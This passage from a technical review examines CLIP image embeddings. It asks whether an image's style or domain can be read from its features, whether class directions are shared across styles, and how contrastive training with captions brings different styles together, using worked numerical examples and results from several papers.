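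A classifier that uses only the sign of the first number labels all four images correctly. A model can therefore recognise objects perfectly across styles even when the domain is easy to identify from its features, so Kawamura and colleagues are not justified in inferring overlap from robustness.

Changing the numbers can break the other properties without causing any classification errors. If the second number is 3 or −3 instead of 0.3 or −0.3, the dog photo is 6 away from the dog sketch but still 2 away from the cat photo, so its nearest neighbour is now a different animal in the same style. The step from cat to dog is still (2, 0) in both styles, and the classifier still makes no mistakes. If instead the photos keep their original positions and the dog sketch moves to (0.8, −0.6) and the cat sketch to (−0.8, 0.6), each image is still nearest to the same animal in the other style. The step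 from cat to dog now differs by about 37 degrees between the two styles, but the classifier is still right every time. Good accuracy in every style therefore shows only that the class directions are similar enough to give the right labels, and they can differ quite a lot before any label changes.

Real collections have many photographs of dogs, which complicates the idea of mixed neighbours. A second dog photo at (1.1, 0.3) would be 0.1 away from the first, much closer than any sketch. The useful comparison is between the distance to the same kind of object in another style and the distance to a different kind of object in the same style.

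### What a plot can hide

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and with that many, two domains can look thoroughly mixed and still be easy to tell apart. For example, in an embedding of 100 independent numbers, photographs might average 0.3 on each number and sketches −0.3, with individual images scattered around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the domain from the sign of a single number is right 62% of the time. Using the sign of the sum of all 100 is right 99.9% of the time, because the differences between the domains add up faster than the scatter does. Yet the domains still look mixed when judged by distance alone, because two photographs are typically about 14.1 apart and a photograph and a sketch only slightly more, about 15.4.

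Kawamura and colleagues' main visual evidence is a t-SNE plot of CLIP's features for Mini DomainNet, a reduced DomainNet with 126 classes and four domains (clipart, painting, real and sketch). The domains look mixed in the plot. t-SNE draws high-dimensional data on a page by converting the distances between images into weights that fall steeply with distance, then arranging points so that their weights match the original ones as closely as possible. This keeps close neighbours together but preserves little else. If the object largely determines which images are close, the plot will show clumps of the same object, each containing several styles. A small shift shared by all sketches, like the −0.6 in the four-image example, has no axis in the plot and may not be visible.

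The plot is therefore some evidence that neighbours are mixed, but very little evidence that the domain can't be read from the features. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning about their plot of paintings, made with a related method called UMAP. Paintings whose style CLIP identified correctly are mixed with those it got wrong, but the researchers say the drastic reduction to three dimensions may have caused this.

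Other plots of CLIP features do show style. *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (2026) gave the same prompt to ten fine-tuned versions of the image generator SDXL, then used t-SNE to plot the images' features from a frozen CLIP (one whose weights were left unchanged). Images from the three anime generators were reasonably well separated from the photorealistic and other stylised ones. Using one prompt keeps the subject roughly constant, so style is the largest remaining difference between the images. Each generator may also leave traces of its own, which would help to separate them. Mini DomainNet, by contrast, has 126 kinds of object, and the differences between them can easily obscure differences in style.

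The choice of domains also matters. *UMFC* (2024) uses DomainNet images and concludes that CLIP's image encoder prioritises domain information over class information, which is nearly the opposite of what Kawamura and colleagues concluded. The paper points to a visible gap between the features of different domains, and gives quickdraw and infograph as examples of styles far from natural images. Mini DomainNet contains neither of these, so the two plots may disagree mainly because they show different images.

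Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, compared several benchmarks and found that the domains within each one cluster strongly and are not well separated. They plotted the features using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and scored the distance between each pair of domains. This finding is about relative distance. Sketches and photographs of the same 65 household objects may well be close together on a scale that also covers benchmarks with other objects, but a classifier might still easily tell the sketches from the photographs.

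### Where the figure of 25.80% comes from

Kawamura and colleagues also measured how often a classifier could tell which of Office-Home's four domains an image came from. Random guessing gives 25%. The classifier's accuracy was 25.80% before unlearning, their term for changing the model so that it fails on a chosen domain, and 79.43% after they applied their full method to the art domain. If no classifier could do better than 25.80% with CLIP's original features, the domain would be unreadable from those features.

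That depends on whether anyone had trained the classifier on the original features, and the paper does not indicate that anyone had. The only domain classifier it describes using for this question is a single fully connected layer. This layer is trained during unlearning, through a loss term that penalises wrong domain predictions, so it is untrained before unlearning starts. Neither the main text nor the appendix describes another way of obtaining the "before" figure, and a layer with random weights would score about 25% on any features.

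A third figure fits this explanation. Kawamura and colleagues also ran their method with the loss term for domains and one other component removed, and the accuracy was 31.06%. In that version, too, the procedure they describe would leave the domain classifier untrained. So the jump from 25.80% to 79.43% may largely reflect the difference between an untrained classifier and a trained one. Kawamura and colleagues present the jump as evidence that their method separated the domains. That may also be true, but we can't tell from these numbers how much of the separation was there already.

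One experiment in the appendix is hard to reconcile with the idea that the domain can't be read from CLIP embeddings. Kawamura and colleagues hid the domain labels of 30% to 70% of the training images, trained a domain classifier on the rest, and used its guesses in place of the hidden labels. Unlearning worked better with the guesses than without them. Guesses at chance level would have been wrong for three images out of four, so they would have been unlikely to help. However, the paper doesn't specify which features the classifier used, and the domain may have been easier to identify from those than from the original CLIP embeddings.

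*Control-CLIP* (2025) provides a more direct comparison by measuring how accurately CLIP and several fine-tuned variants identify an image's style. Plain CLIP does this by comparing the image with texts that name the styles. One variant, CLIP-Adapter, adds a small trainable network on top of the frozen encoders. Here it was trained on style labels, with 16 examples per category. The figures are accuracies in per cent. VLCS consists of photographs from four older collections, each treated as a domain.

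| Dataset | Plain CLIP, styles named in text | CLIP-Adapter, trained on style labels |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 69.8 | 79.8 |
| Office-Home | 50.3 | 85.5 |
| VLCS | 25.0 | 85.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.0 | 63.1 |

On Office-Home, plain CLIP with no training on the task gets about twice the accuracy that Kawamura and colleagues report, and the adapter gets more than three times that accuracy. A better encoder is unlikely to be the reason, because plain CLIP recognises 71.8% of Office-Home objects in *Control-CLIP*, slightly below the 74.3% that Kawamura and colleagues' model averages over the four domains.

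VLCS shows even more clearly that a chance-level score doesn't mean the features lack the information. Plain CLIP scores 25.0% at telling its four collections apart, which is chance, while a small trained network (an adapter) on the same encoder scores 85.6%. Text descriptions were a poor way to extract the information, presumably because there is no good phrase for the difference between one old photo collection and another. A plain linear probe (a linear classifier fitted to frozen features) would be a cleaner test, since the adapter isn't strictly linear, but the adapter's score is enough to show that the domain can be read from the features.

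By contrast, Asperti and colleagues found that visible defects in AI-generated paintings, such as extra fingers and distorted anatomy, seem nearly impossible to detect from CLIP embeddings. They used linear regression to predict people's ratings of these defects from the embeddings, and it explained almost none of the variation. If CLIP's features concealed the domain, a classifier trained to identify it should fail in the same way.

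### Overlapping subspaces

Udupa, Harandi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Unlearning*, measured overlap without relying on a plot or a classifier. They took the features of two domains at each layer of the image encoder and found the top $k$ singular vectors of each. These are the $k$ directions at right angles to one another that capture as much as possible of the size of a domain's features, and together they span a subspace. The overlap between domains $P$ and $Q$ is the mean cosine of the principal angles between their subspaces:

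$$\mathrm{overlap}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\!\left(U_P^{\top}U_Q\right)$$

The columns of $U_P$ and $U_Q$ are the two sets of singular vectors, and $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of $U_P^\top U_Q$, which equals the cosine of the $i$-th principal angle between the two subspaces. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

Udupa and colleagues found very high overlap in nearly every layer between the domain they wanted the model to forget and the domains they wanted it to keep. DomainNet's domains overlapped more than those of PACS. The researchers blame this overlap for the poor results of an existing unlearning method that relies on distinct subspaces, which did especially badly on DomainNet.

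High overlap does not show that the domain is hidden, as the four-image example demonstrates. Among the two photos, the squares of the first number add up to 2 and the squares of the second to 0.18, so the top singular vector is (1, 0). The calculation for the sketches is identical. With $k=1$ the overlap is therefore exactly 1, its maximum, even though the second number still identifies the domain of every image. The subspace does not depend on which side of the origin the images are on, so a shift from 0.3 to −0.3 leaves it unchanged.

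The overlap also needs a baseline, since even random subspaces aren't quite at right angles. In a layer with 768 numbers per image, the principal angles between two random 48-dimensional subspaces have a typical cosine of about 0.25, so values near 1 would mean far more overlap than chance.

High overlap is evidence that photographs and sketches vary along the same set of directions, which must be roughly true if they share class directions. It doesn't guarantee that each direction has the same meaning in both domains. The direction that separates dogs from cats among photographs could separate cars from lorries among sketches, and the overlap would be just as high.

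### Reading style and authorship from paintings

Distinguishing art movements is a harder test of whether style can be read from embeddings, because two paintings from different movements have more in common than a photograph and a pencil sketch. Ashton (2026), in *Style or Signature?*, collected 320 paintings from four twentieth-century movements, with eight artists per movement and ten works per artist. Without fine-tuning CLIP, Ashton predicted each painting's movement by taking the most common movement among the five other paintings with the most similar CLIP embeddings. The predictions were correct for 86.9% of the paintings, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

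A method like this can succeed by recognising painters instead of movements. If four of the five paintings nearest to a Dalí are also by Dalí, the method will label the painting "Surrealism" whether or not Surrealist paintings have anything in common. Ashton therefore repeated the test with all other works by the same painter removed. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Movement | All other paintings available | Same painter's works removed |
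|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionism | 97.5 | 85.0 |
| Cubism | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Impressionism | 93.8 | 90.0 |
| Surrealism | 71.3 | 51.3 |
| Overall | 86.9 | 76.6 |

About ten percentage points of the original accuracy came from recognising the painter, and the rest remained when each painter's other works were excluded. The loss was largest for Surrealism, and two painters account for much of it. With their own works excluded, only 10% of Miró's paintings and 20% of Masson's were classified as Surrealist. The embeddings hold a lot of information about individual painters. When Ashton used the five nearest neighbours to predict the artist, 46.6% of the predictions were correct, compared with 3.1% for guessing among 32 artists. For Arshile Gorky, an extreme case, 90% of the paintings were attributed to the right artist, but only 20% were classified as Abstract Expressionist when Gorky's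 other works were excluded.

Ashton also computed silhouette scores, which compare an image's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. The scores run from −1 to 1. The average was only 0.066, and the average for Surrealism was slightly negative. An image's neighbours still identified its movement in most cases, although a score this low would normally suggest that the groups barely exist. Similarly, the imaginary embeddings of 100 numbers would have a silhouette score of about 0.08, even though their domain is readable 99.9% of the time. Style can therefore be readable when clustering is weak, and much of the disagreement about CLIP's feature space comes from treating weak clustering as evidence against a readable style.

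Ashton's result warrants caution because the collection is small and the movements differ in subject as well as style. Impressionists painted a lot of gardens and riversides, while many Abstract Expressionist works show no objects, so some of the 76.6% may come from what the paintings depict. The pattern also held for a larger CLIP, a network trained on images without text, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. Readable style is therefore not unique to CLIP and doesn't require training on captions.

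Larger collections give similar results for authorship. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) trained a two-layer network on frozen CLIP embeddings to identify which of 372 artists made a painting. The network was right for 72.8% of held-out images. A majority vote across each artist's held-out works picked the right artist in 89.3% of cases. Subject matter must help here too, since many painters returned to the same scenes, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

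In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) applied PCA, which uses no labels, to the CLIP embeddings of human and AI-generated paintings. The two kinds separated substantially along the first two principal directions. The separation survived conversion to greyscale, cropping and heavy downsampling, so it doesn't come from colour or fine pixel noise alone. The two sets are still relatively close together in the full space. Ashton likewise found embeddings that were close together but could still be told apart.

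CLIP's features may pick up something other than style as a person would understand it. Asperti altered AI-generated paintings almost invisibly to push their embeddings along the first principal direction. In one case, the painting moved by 0.47 in the plane of the two directions, though no pixel value changed by more than 4.4% of its range. That is a large distance on a plot where the example paintings started between −0.45 and 0.03 on the first axis. The domain read from CLIP's features can therefore depend on cues that people don't notice. Such cues may be easy to remove or fake, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the domain as a switch.

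Some systems rely on identifying an image's domain from its features. *Language as an Anchor* (2025) describes methods for models that learn new domains one after another. Several of these methods average the frozen encoder's features over each domain's training images, then load the parameters for the domain whose average is closest to a new image's features. One of the classifiers Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried for separating natural images from renditions was a nearest-average classifier of this kind, built on CLIP.

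### Do neighbours share an object or a style?

Images in different styles can still be neighbours in feature space. Even when the style is perfectly readable from the features, the object can have more influence on the image's position.

Asperti and colleagues tested both on 1,521 paintings and drawings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. They first had CLIP match each work with a short summary of its description. CLIP's largest transformer encoder, at its highest resolution, ranked the right summary first out of 1,521 for 81.4% of the works. When the same model chose among texts of the form "an artwork in [style] style", it ranked the right style first for only 45.7%, although there were far fewer styles than summaries. Many of its mistakes confused related styles, such as Baroque and Rococo.

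The gap suggests that content is the stronger signal, but the two tasks aren't fully comparable. The summaries mention style and period as well as subject, and the paper's printed example also names the painter, so the matching task wasn't purely about content. The style task depends on how well the text encoder captures the look that a phrase like "Academic style" refers to. The margins were tiny. One Post-Impressionist painting had a similarity of 0.167 with its own style and 0.171 with "Academic". As with VLCS, style can be readable even when the result with text is poor.

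The researchers then looked at nearest neighbours directly. They picked pairs of neighbouring paintings in which CLIP identified the style of one correctly and the other incorrectly, and found pairs with the same subject but different styles. They conclude that CLIP prioritises objects, scenes and composition over brushwork and palette. This is the most relevant observation about mixed neighbours so far, but it is based on selected examples. It would be far more informative to count, across all the paintings, how often the same subject in another style is nearer than another subject in the same style.

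Kempf and colleagues measured how many features a class shares across domains. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and compared each class's 5 to 20 most important features in one domain with those in another. The overlap was 3.4 or 6.9 percentage points higher, depending on the comparison, in models trained on more varied domains than in models trained on natural images alone. So the embeddings of a sketched dog and a photographed dog share some features, and training on more styles modestly increases the overlap.

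Kempf and colleagues also found that closeness in feature space isn't enough by itself for recognition to generalise. When they replaced captions that named the style with captions that didn't, the embeddings of different domains became more closely aligned, but recognition of doodles from classes the model had never seen as doodles did not improve.

### Is the shift between styles the same for every object?

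Shared class directions have a convenient equivalent. Write $\mu_{c,d}$ for the average embedding of class $c$ in domain $d$, and suppose that going from photographs to sketches adds the same shift $s$ to every class. Then

$$\mu_{\text{dog,sketch}}-\mu_{\text{cat,sketch}}=(\mu_{\text{dog,photo}}+s)-(\mu_{\text{cat,photo}}+s)=\mu_{\text{dog,photo}}-\mu_{\text{cat,photo}}$$

and the step from cat to dog is the same in both domains. The argument also works in reverse: if the steps between classes are the same in both domains, every class must have the same shift. In the four-image example, $s$ is (0, −0.6) for dogs and for cats. Anyone who finds a common shift has therefore found shared class directions and, unless the shift is zero, a readable domain as well.

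In *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for such a shift and tried to describe it in words. For each class, they averaged the CLIP embeddings of the images in each of two domains and subtracted one average from the other. They then used a captioning program to search for the text whose embedding best matched the difference. The program found descriptions with a CLIPScore (a measure of image-text fit based on cosine similarity) above 0.9, and most of them described the change of style. Across all classes, the most common words in the descriptions were style words such as "sketch" and "sculpture", along with background words such as "white".

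The same few words keep coming up across classes, which suggests that the classes' shifts are related. The evidence is fairly loose, because the program searches for text that scores well, which partly guarantees a high score, and because two shifts can both resemble the word "sketch" without being equal. Zeng and colleagues also found that some concepts change more than others. The similarity of apple images to "red color" differs a lot between photographs and sketches, while their similarity to "round shape" differs much less. The shift for apples evidently includes a loss of redness that the shift for zebras would not.

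*SHED* (2026) uses the common shift to fine-tune CLIP. It subtracts a domain's average embedding from the embedding of each image in that domain, on the assumption that what remains is mainly information about the class. The resulting embeddings are highly similar to correspondingly adjusted text embeddings for the right classes, as expected if the shift is largely shared. In the four-image example, subtraction moves both dogs to (1, 0) and both cats to (−1, 0), which removes the difference between domains without changing the difference between classes. Uneven classes cause the same problem as in CORAL. If 90% of the sketches were dogs, subtraction would put the sketched dogs at (0.2, 0), far from the photographed dogs.

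Zero-shot classification also tests whether styles share directions, because it applies one set of text embeddings to every style. Kawamura and colleagues used the text "a photo of a" plus the class name for all images, even drawings. On Mini DomainNet, CLIP's accuracy was 87.9% for real images, 80.6% for clipart, 78.1% for paintings and 72.5% for sketches. Guessing among the 126 classes would give less than 1%. The difference between the text embeddings for "dog" and "cat" must therefore point in a direction that helps tell dogs from cats in all four domains. On the full DomainNet, with 345 classes, the same model scored 83.4% on real images, 50.0% on infographs and only 14.9% on quickdraw doodles.

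The result for doodles looks like a failure of shared directions, and may partly be one. But a common shift can cause errors even when the class directions are identical. If $u$ is the embedding an image would have as a photograph and $w_c$ is the text embedding of class $c$, then ignoring the rescaling to length 1, the doodle's similarity to that class is

$$(u+s)\cdot w_c=u\cdot w_c+s\cdot w_c$$

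The shift makes no difference to the label if $s\cdot w_c$ is the same for every class. However, DomainNet has classes called "line" and "squiggle", and *UMFC* reports that CLIP is strongly biased towards them on doodles. On paintings, it favours "paintcan" and "paintbrush". In an invented example, a photograph of a snake has a similarity of 0.24 with "snake" and 0.20 with "squiggle". If drawing the snake as a doodle adds 0.01 to its similarity with "snake" and 0.06 to its similarity with "squiggle", CLIP will label it a squiggle. A doodle also contains much less information than a photograph, so we should expect low accuracy whatever the geometry.

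Zeng and colleagues ran a more demanding test, in which the classifier learns its directions from photographs. They fitted a linear probe to CLIP embeddings of photographs and applied it to images of the same classes in another style. The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of zero-shot CLIP, in per cent.

| Classes and new style | Zero-shot, photographs | Zero-shot, new style | Probe, photographs | Probe, new style |
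|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, paintings | 62.2 | 52.8 | 82.0 | 61.4 |
| Animals, clipart | 95.7 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 86.8 |
| Animals, sculptures | 91.3 | 82.1 | 96.8 | 74.4 |
| Vehicles, 3D renders | 71.8 | 66.3 | 93.7 | 63.8 |

When the style changes, the probe's accuracy falls by 10 to 30 points and zero-shot accuracy falls by 5 to 10. On three of the four sets, the probe is more accurate than zero-shot classification on photographs but less accurate after the change. Some of the features that separate classes in photographs evidently don't separate them in other styles, and training only on photographs gives the probe no way to identify which ones. Text embeddings seem to provide directions that transfer better, at least for common animals and vehicles. For bird species, whose names are a weak guide to appearance, the probe remains more accurate even on paintings. The probe's drop in accuracy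 isn't an exact measure of how far class directions diverge, since the probe may also respond to the shift itself. A better test would measure the angles between classifiers fitted in different domains.

The evidence is strongly against the claim that an image's domain can't be read from its features. Small classifiers and even simple neighbour votes recover style from frozen features, and the one chance-level result probably came from an untrained classifier. Of the three claims, the claim that classes share directions across domains has the best support, as an approximation that holds well for clipart, paintings and ordinary sketches but less well for doodles. Mixed neighbours are plausible, but the evidence so far is limited to plots, selected pairs and a partial overlap of features. Because CLIP's features do distinguish sketches from photographs, any difficulty in making it fail on sketches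 alone must have another cause. A more likely one is that the directions that identify a sketched dog also identify a photographed one.

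## How contrastive training can bring different styles together

The usual explanation for why CLIP's class directions are similar across styles is that captions tend to name the object in an image and often leave out its style. The loss pulls each image towards its own caption, so it pulls a photograph and a sketch towards the same place if both have the caption "my dog Rex". This explanation is broadly right, but it doesn't mean that the style disappears from the embedding.

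### The caption argument, step by step

Captions name objects far more often than styles. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection used to train some OpenCLIP models, for 146 visual concepts in 15 groups. On average, a concept in their "object" group appears in 1.63% of captions, while one in the post-processing group, probably the closest to style, appears in 0.0118%, about 140 times less often. Part of that gap may arise because fewer images show the rarer concepts, which the count doesn't adjust for. Rare mentions can still matter, because at these rates a batch of 32,768 captions would mention a typical object about 530 times and a typical kind of post-processing about four times.

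Although the loss pulls an image towards its caption, it depends only on differences in similarity, so it can be low even when every image is far from every text. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) shows that a gap between image and text embeddings can remain after training has minimised a contrastive loss. Images with the same caption gather at a similar position relative to other images, but that position may be some distance from the caption.

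Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, made the last step of the argument precise. They replaced CLIP's loss with a similar one that is easier to analyse, the spectral contrastive loss. They proved that the best image encoder under this loss is the same, up to rotation and scaling, as one trained on images alone to match pairs $x, x'$ drawn with probability

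$$P(x,x')=\sum_t P(t)\,P(x\mid t)\,P(x'\mid t)$$

where $t$ runs over all captions. In other words, one picks a caption at random and then picks two images that carry it. Image-text training behaves as if it had been told that those two images match.

Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with SimCLR, which learns from images alone by matching two altered versions of the same picture. Both models trained on the same 15 million images. The researchers used the features of 1,000 photographs in ten classes to estimate how often each method matches images from different classes. The estimate was 0.60 for CLIP and 0.85 for SimCLR, while random pairing would give about 0.9. Captions are evidently a better, though still noisy, guide to which images belong together than crops and colour changes are.

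On the web, however, few images share a caption word for word. *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph* (2023) points out that the graph linking images to their captions may consist largely of isolated pairs. If a pair is isolated, the loss does not pull its image towards any other image. The argument therefore depends on the text encoder giving "my dog Rex" and "our dog at the beach" similar embeddings.

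### Captions that name the style

With the caption "a sketch of a dog", the argument depends even more on the text encoder. This caption and the caption of a photographed dog both contain the word "dog", and an encoder that reuses what it has learned about that word will place the two captions near each other. If the encoder treated each whole phrase as an arbitrary code, sketched and photographed dogs would have no caption in common, and training would not pull them together.

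The loss is also lower when the image encoder records the style. Suppose that 1% of the captions in a batch of 32,768 mention a dog, and that 5% of those call the picture a sketch. Given one of these sketches, an encoder that recognises the dog but not the style can at best split its probability evenly over about 328 captions, for a loss of $\log 328\approx5.8$. If it also recognises that the picture is a sketch, only about 16 captions are left and the loss falls to 2.8. Captions like these favour an embedding with one part for the object and another for the style, as in the four-image example, where the first number gave the animal and the second gave the domain.

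### When captions never mention the style

Cai and colleagues recently proposed a theory of what happens to information that captions leave out. They represent an image as a list of variables, such as shape, colour and size. Captions describe some of these correctly, omit some and describe others wrongly. Under the theory's assumptions, the best encoders produce embeddings that depend only on the variables that captions describe correctly. If captions never mentioned style, the embedding would have no separate record of it.

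The researchers tested this on photographs of objects that vary in colour, shape, size, camera height and background. They wrote captions from templates, adding one property at a time. Classifiers could use the image embeddings to predict properties that the captions mentioned, but did poorly on those that the captions omitted. In a second set of computer-generated images, some properties were correlated, so captions that mentioned an object's position also made its colour partly predictable. Embeddings could retain information about style in the same way if, for example, sketches tend to have white backgrounds and captions mention the background.

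In the theorem, the embedding has exactly as many numbers as there are correctly reported variables, so it can't hold anything else. CLIP's embedding has 512 numbers and may have room for other information. In the four-image example, suppose the captions "dog" and "cat" have the embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The dog photo at (1, 0.3) and the dog sketch at (1, −0.3) then have the same similarity to each caption, so removing the difference between them would barely lower the loss. Scaling the vectors to length 1 adds only a slight penalty for this difference, because each dog image then has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with its caption instead of 1.

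Experiments with made-up captions also support the weaker claim that incomplete captions make a model favour objects over other properties. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) used images of digits with several visual attributes and varied how many attributes the captions mentioned. Fuller captions reduced the bias towards the digit and improved accuracy. The bias persisted even when attribute words were more common than digit words in the dataset as a whole, so word frequency can't be its main cause.

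### Xue and colleagues' two mechanisms

The caption argument explains why styles might end up together, but not why a model should ignore misleading cues that go with an object in training. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, address this by comparing contrastive training with ordinary training on class labels. They use linear encoders and a simplified loss. In that setting, the similarity between an image with features $z$ and a text with features $z'$ is roughly

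$$\text{similarity}\approx\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,z_i\,z'_j$$

where $C_{ij}$ measures how strongly feature $i$ in training images goes with feature $j$ in their captions.

Their first data model has two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$. We can think of them as cows, usually on grass, and camels, usually on sand. Each image has two features. The animal feature is $y$ plus a lot of random variation, because cows differ greatly from one another. The background feature varies very little and matches the animal in almost all training images. In the test data, the background is random.

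A classifier trained on labels relies more on the background because it varies less than the animal. In this model, the classifier weights the background at least 1.5 times as heavily as the animal. Contrastive training is harder because each cow image must be matched to its own caption in a batch with many other cow captions. Differences between the cows help with this, but the grass doesn't because nearly all of them stand on it. Xue and colleagues call this mechanism intra-class contrasting. If the animal feature's variance is 1, an image's similarity to the text "cow" is about twice its animal feature, plus its background feature.

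For a cow with an animal feature of 0.8 on sand (−1), the contrastive score is $2\times0.8-1=0.6$, which is correct because it is positive. The label-trained score is at most $0.8-1.5=-0.7$, so that classifier misclassifies the cow as a camel. Over the whole test distribution, contrastive training is at least 81% accurate in this model, training on labels is at most 67% accurate, and no method can exceed 85%. When the background is misleading, contrastive training is 69% accurate and training on labels is at most 33% accurate. Training on labels is still more accurate on data that resemble the training set, at 99% compared with about 93%.

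The model explains missing texture less well than unusual backgrounds, such as a cow on sand. A pencil sketch of a cow usually has no fur. If the second feature stood for fur texture and were zero in a sketch, both methods would decide by the sign of the first feature and give the same label.

Xue and colleagues' other mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, lets a model learn about one class from pictures of another. If every picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, a label-trained classifier may learn that being green is part of being a tree. A picture labelled "wolf" may have a bare tree in the background, and if the tree is also in the caption, a contrastive model can learn from it that trees needn't be green. By the same reasoning, a caption that includes a dog in the corner of a painting would help the model recognise painted dogs.

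This mechanism needs many classes. The second data model arranges the classes in pairs, with one true feature and one misleading feature per pair. If the misleading feature is ten times as strong as the true one, and both appear at a third of their usual strength in other classes, training on labels reaches at most 60% accuracy. Contrastive training reaches 100%, but the paper's formula guarantees this only with more than 1,792 pairs of classes. If features never appeared outside their own class, contrastive training could not reach 100% this way.

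### What richer captions add

So far the theory has assumed that captions mention everything in the image. With shorter captions, the advantage shrinks. In the cow example, if captions say "cow" without describing the particular cow, accuracy on misleading backgrounds falls from 69% to 50%. Whether they describe the particular patch of grass makes no difference. In the second data model, accuracy is 100% if captions mention background features often enough, and at most 50% if they don't. With about 3,600 pairs of classes and the same strengths as before, captions would need to mention each background feature about half the time to reach 100%.

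The theories of Xue and colleagues and Cai and colleagues agree that captions should describe the object well, but differ on whether they should also describe the rest of the picture. Cai and colleagues argue that leaving something out of the captions can make a model more robust. Xue and colleagues value the other details because they show objects alongside things they rarely appear with.

Xue and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. In training, 99.5% of the low digits had a blue background and 99.5% of the high digits had a red one, each in three shades. The test backgrounds were random. The captions were vectors that could give the exact digit and shade or only the general category. Contrastive training beat training on labels when enough captions gave the exact digit. Whether they also gave the exact shade hardly mattered,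 as the theory predicted.

The tests on real images are less conclusive. Xue and colleagues used MSCOCO, a set of captioned photographs, and about 297,000 images from Conceptual Captions, a larger web collection. They measured average accuracy on six ImageNet-style test sets, of which only ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R focus on style. At the same accuracy on familiar images, models trained contrastively were more robust than models trained on labels, and replacing the captions with class names removed some of that robustness. But in both comparisons, the researchers trained only small networks on top of CLIP's frozen encoders, which had already learned from 400 million captioned images. In a third experiment, they trained the whole model and found that robustness fell when the loss stopped contrasting images with other captions from the same class. This is evidence that contrasting within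 a class improves robustness, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement concerns style. The researchers conclude that the loss and rich captions are both crucial, whereas an earlier experimental study found that they matter little.

### Domains that stay apart

As the four-image example showed, domains don't need to come together for recognition to carry over. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) argues that contrastive training can keep photographs and sketches far apart and still arrange the classes the same way within each. Its main experiments use SwAV, MoCo and SimCLR, all trained on images alone. The theory doesn't include captions either, so neither it nor these experiments test the caption argument directly.

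Image-only contrastive training makes two altered copies of a picture, for example by cropping it or removing its colour, and gives them similar embeddings. A small grey crop of a clock photograph may look much like a crop of a clock sketch. Such resemblances link different images in a graph, in which the weight between two images is the probability that they arise as altered copies of the same original. Shen and colleagues define three connectivities:

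- $\alpha$ links the same class across domains, such as a clock photo and a clock sketch.
- $\beta$ links different classes within a domain, such as a clock photo and a butterfly photo.
- $\gamma$ links images that differ in both, such as a clock photo and a butterfly sketch.

A fourth quantity, $\rho$, describes the link between images of the same class and domain. The condition for transfer is that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both larger than $\gamma$ and smaller than $\rho$. Roughly, an alteration should be more likely to change the apparent class or domain alone than both at once.

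As a numerical example, take one image of each kind and relative weights of $\rho=10$, $\alpha=3$, $\beta=4$ and $\gamma=1$. With the spectral loss, training finds the patterns across the images that account for most of the graph. Each of the four possible patterns has an eigenvalue that measures its importance.

| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue |
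|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma=18$ |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma=10$ |
| Class | + | − | + | − | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma=8$ |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta=4$ |

An encoder with three outputs keeps the three largest patterns and drops the mixed one. The constant pattern is the same for every image, so we can ignore it. Each remaining output is plus or minus the square root of its eigenvalue. The clock sketch lands at (3.2, 2.8), the butterfly sketch at (3.2, −2.8), the clock photo at (−3.2, 2.8) and the butterfly photo at (−3.2, −2.8). The clock sketch is closer to the butterfly sketch (5.7) than to the clock photo (6.3), so its nearest neighbour has the same style but shows a different object. But a classifier trained on the two sketches will use only the second number, so it will also label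 both photos correctly.

If we swap $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, the mixed pattern has an eigenvalue of 8 and the class pattern has 4, so the encoder keeps the mixed pattern. Clocks then have positive values among sketches and negative values among photos, so a classifier trained on sketches gets every photo wrong. Shen and colleagues generalise the analysis to many classes and prove that, under their condition and with enough images, a linear classifier trained in one domain works in the other, and another linear classifier can tell the domains apart.

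### What Shen and colleagues measured

To estimate connectivity, Shen and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish two groups of altered images, such as clock photos and clock sketches. The more errors a classifier makes, the more connected the groups are. The table gives average error rates, in per cent, for 40 classes in four DomainNet domains. SwAV is one of the contrastive models trained on images alone, and DANN is the older method meant to hide the domain.

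| Features | Same class, different domain ($\alpha$) | Different class, same domain ($\beta$) | Both different ($\gamma$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 27.4 | 32.9 | 25.1 |
| SwAV | 7.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| DANN | 13.6 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

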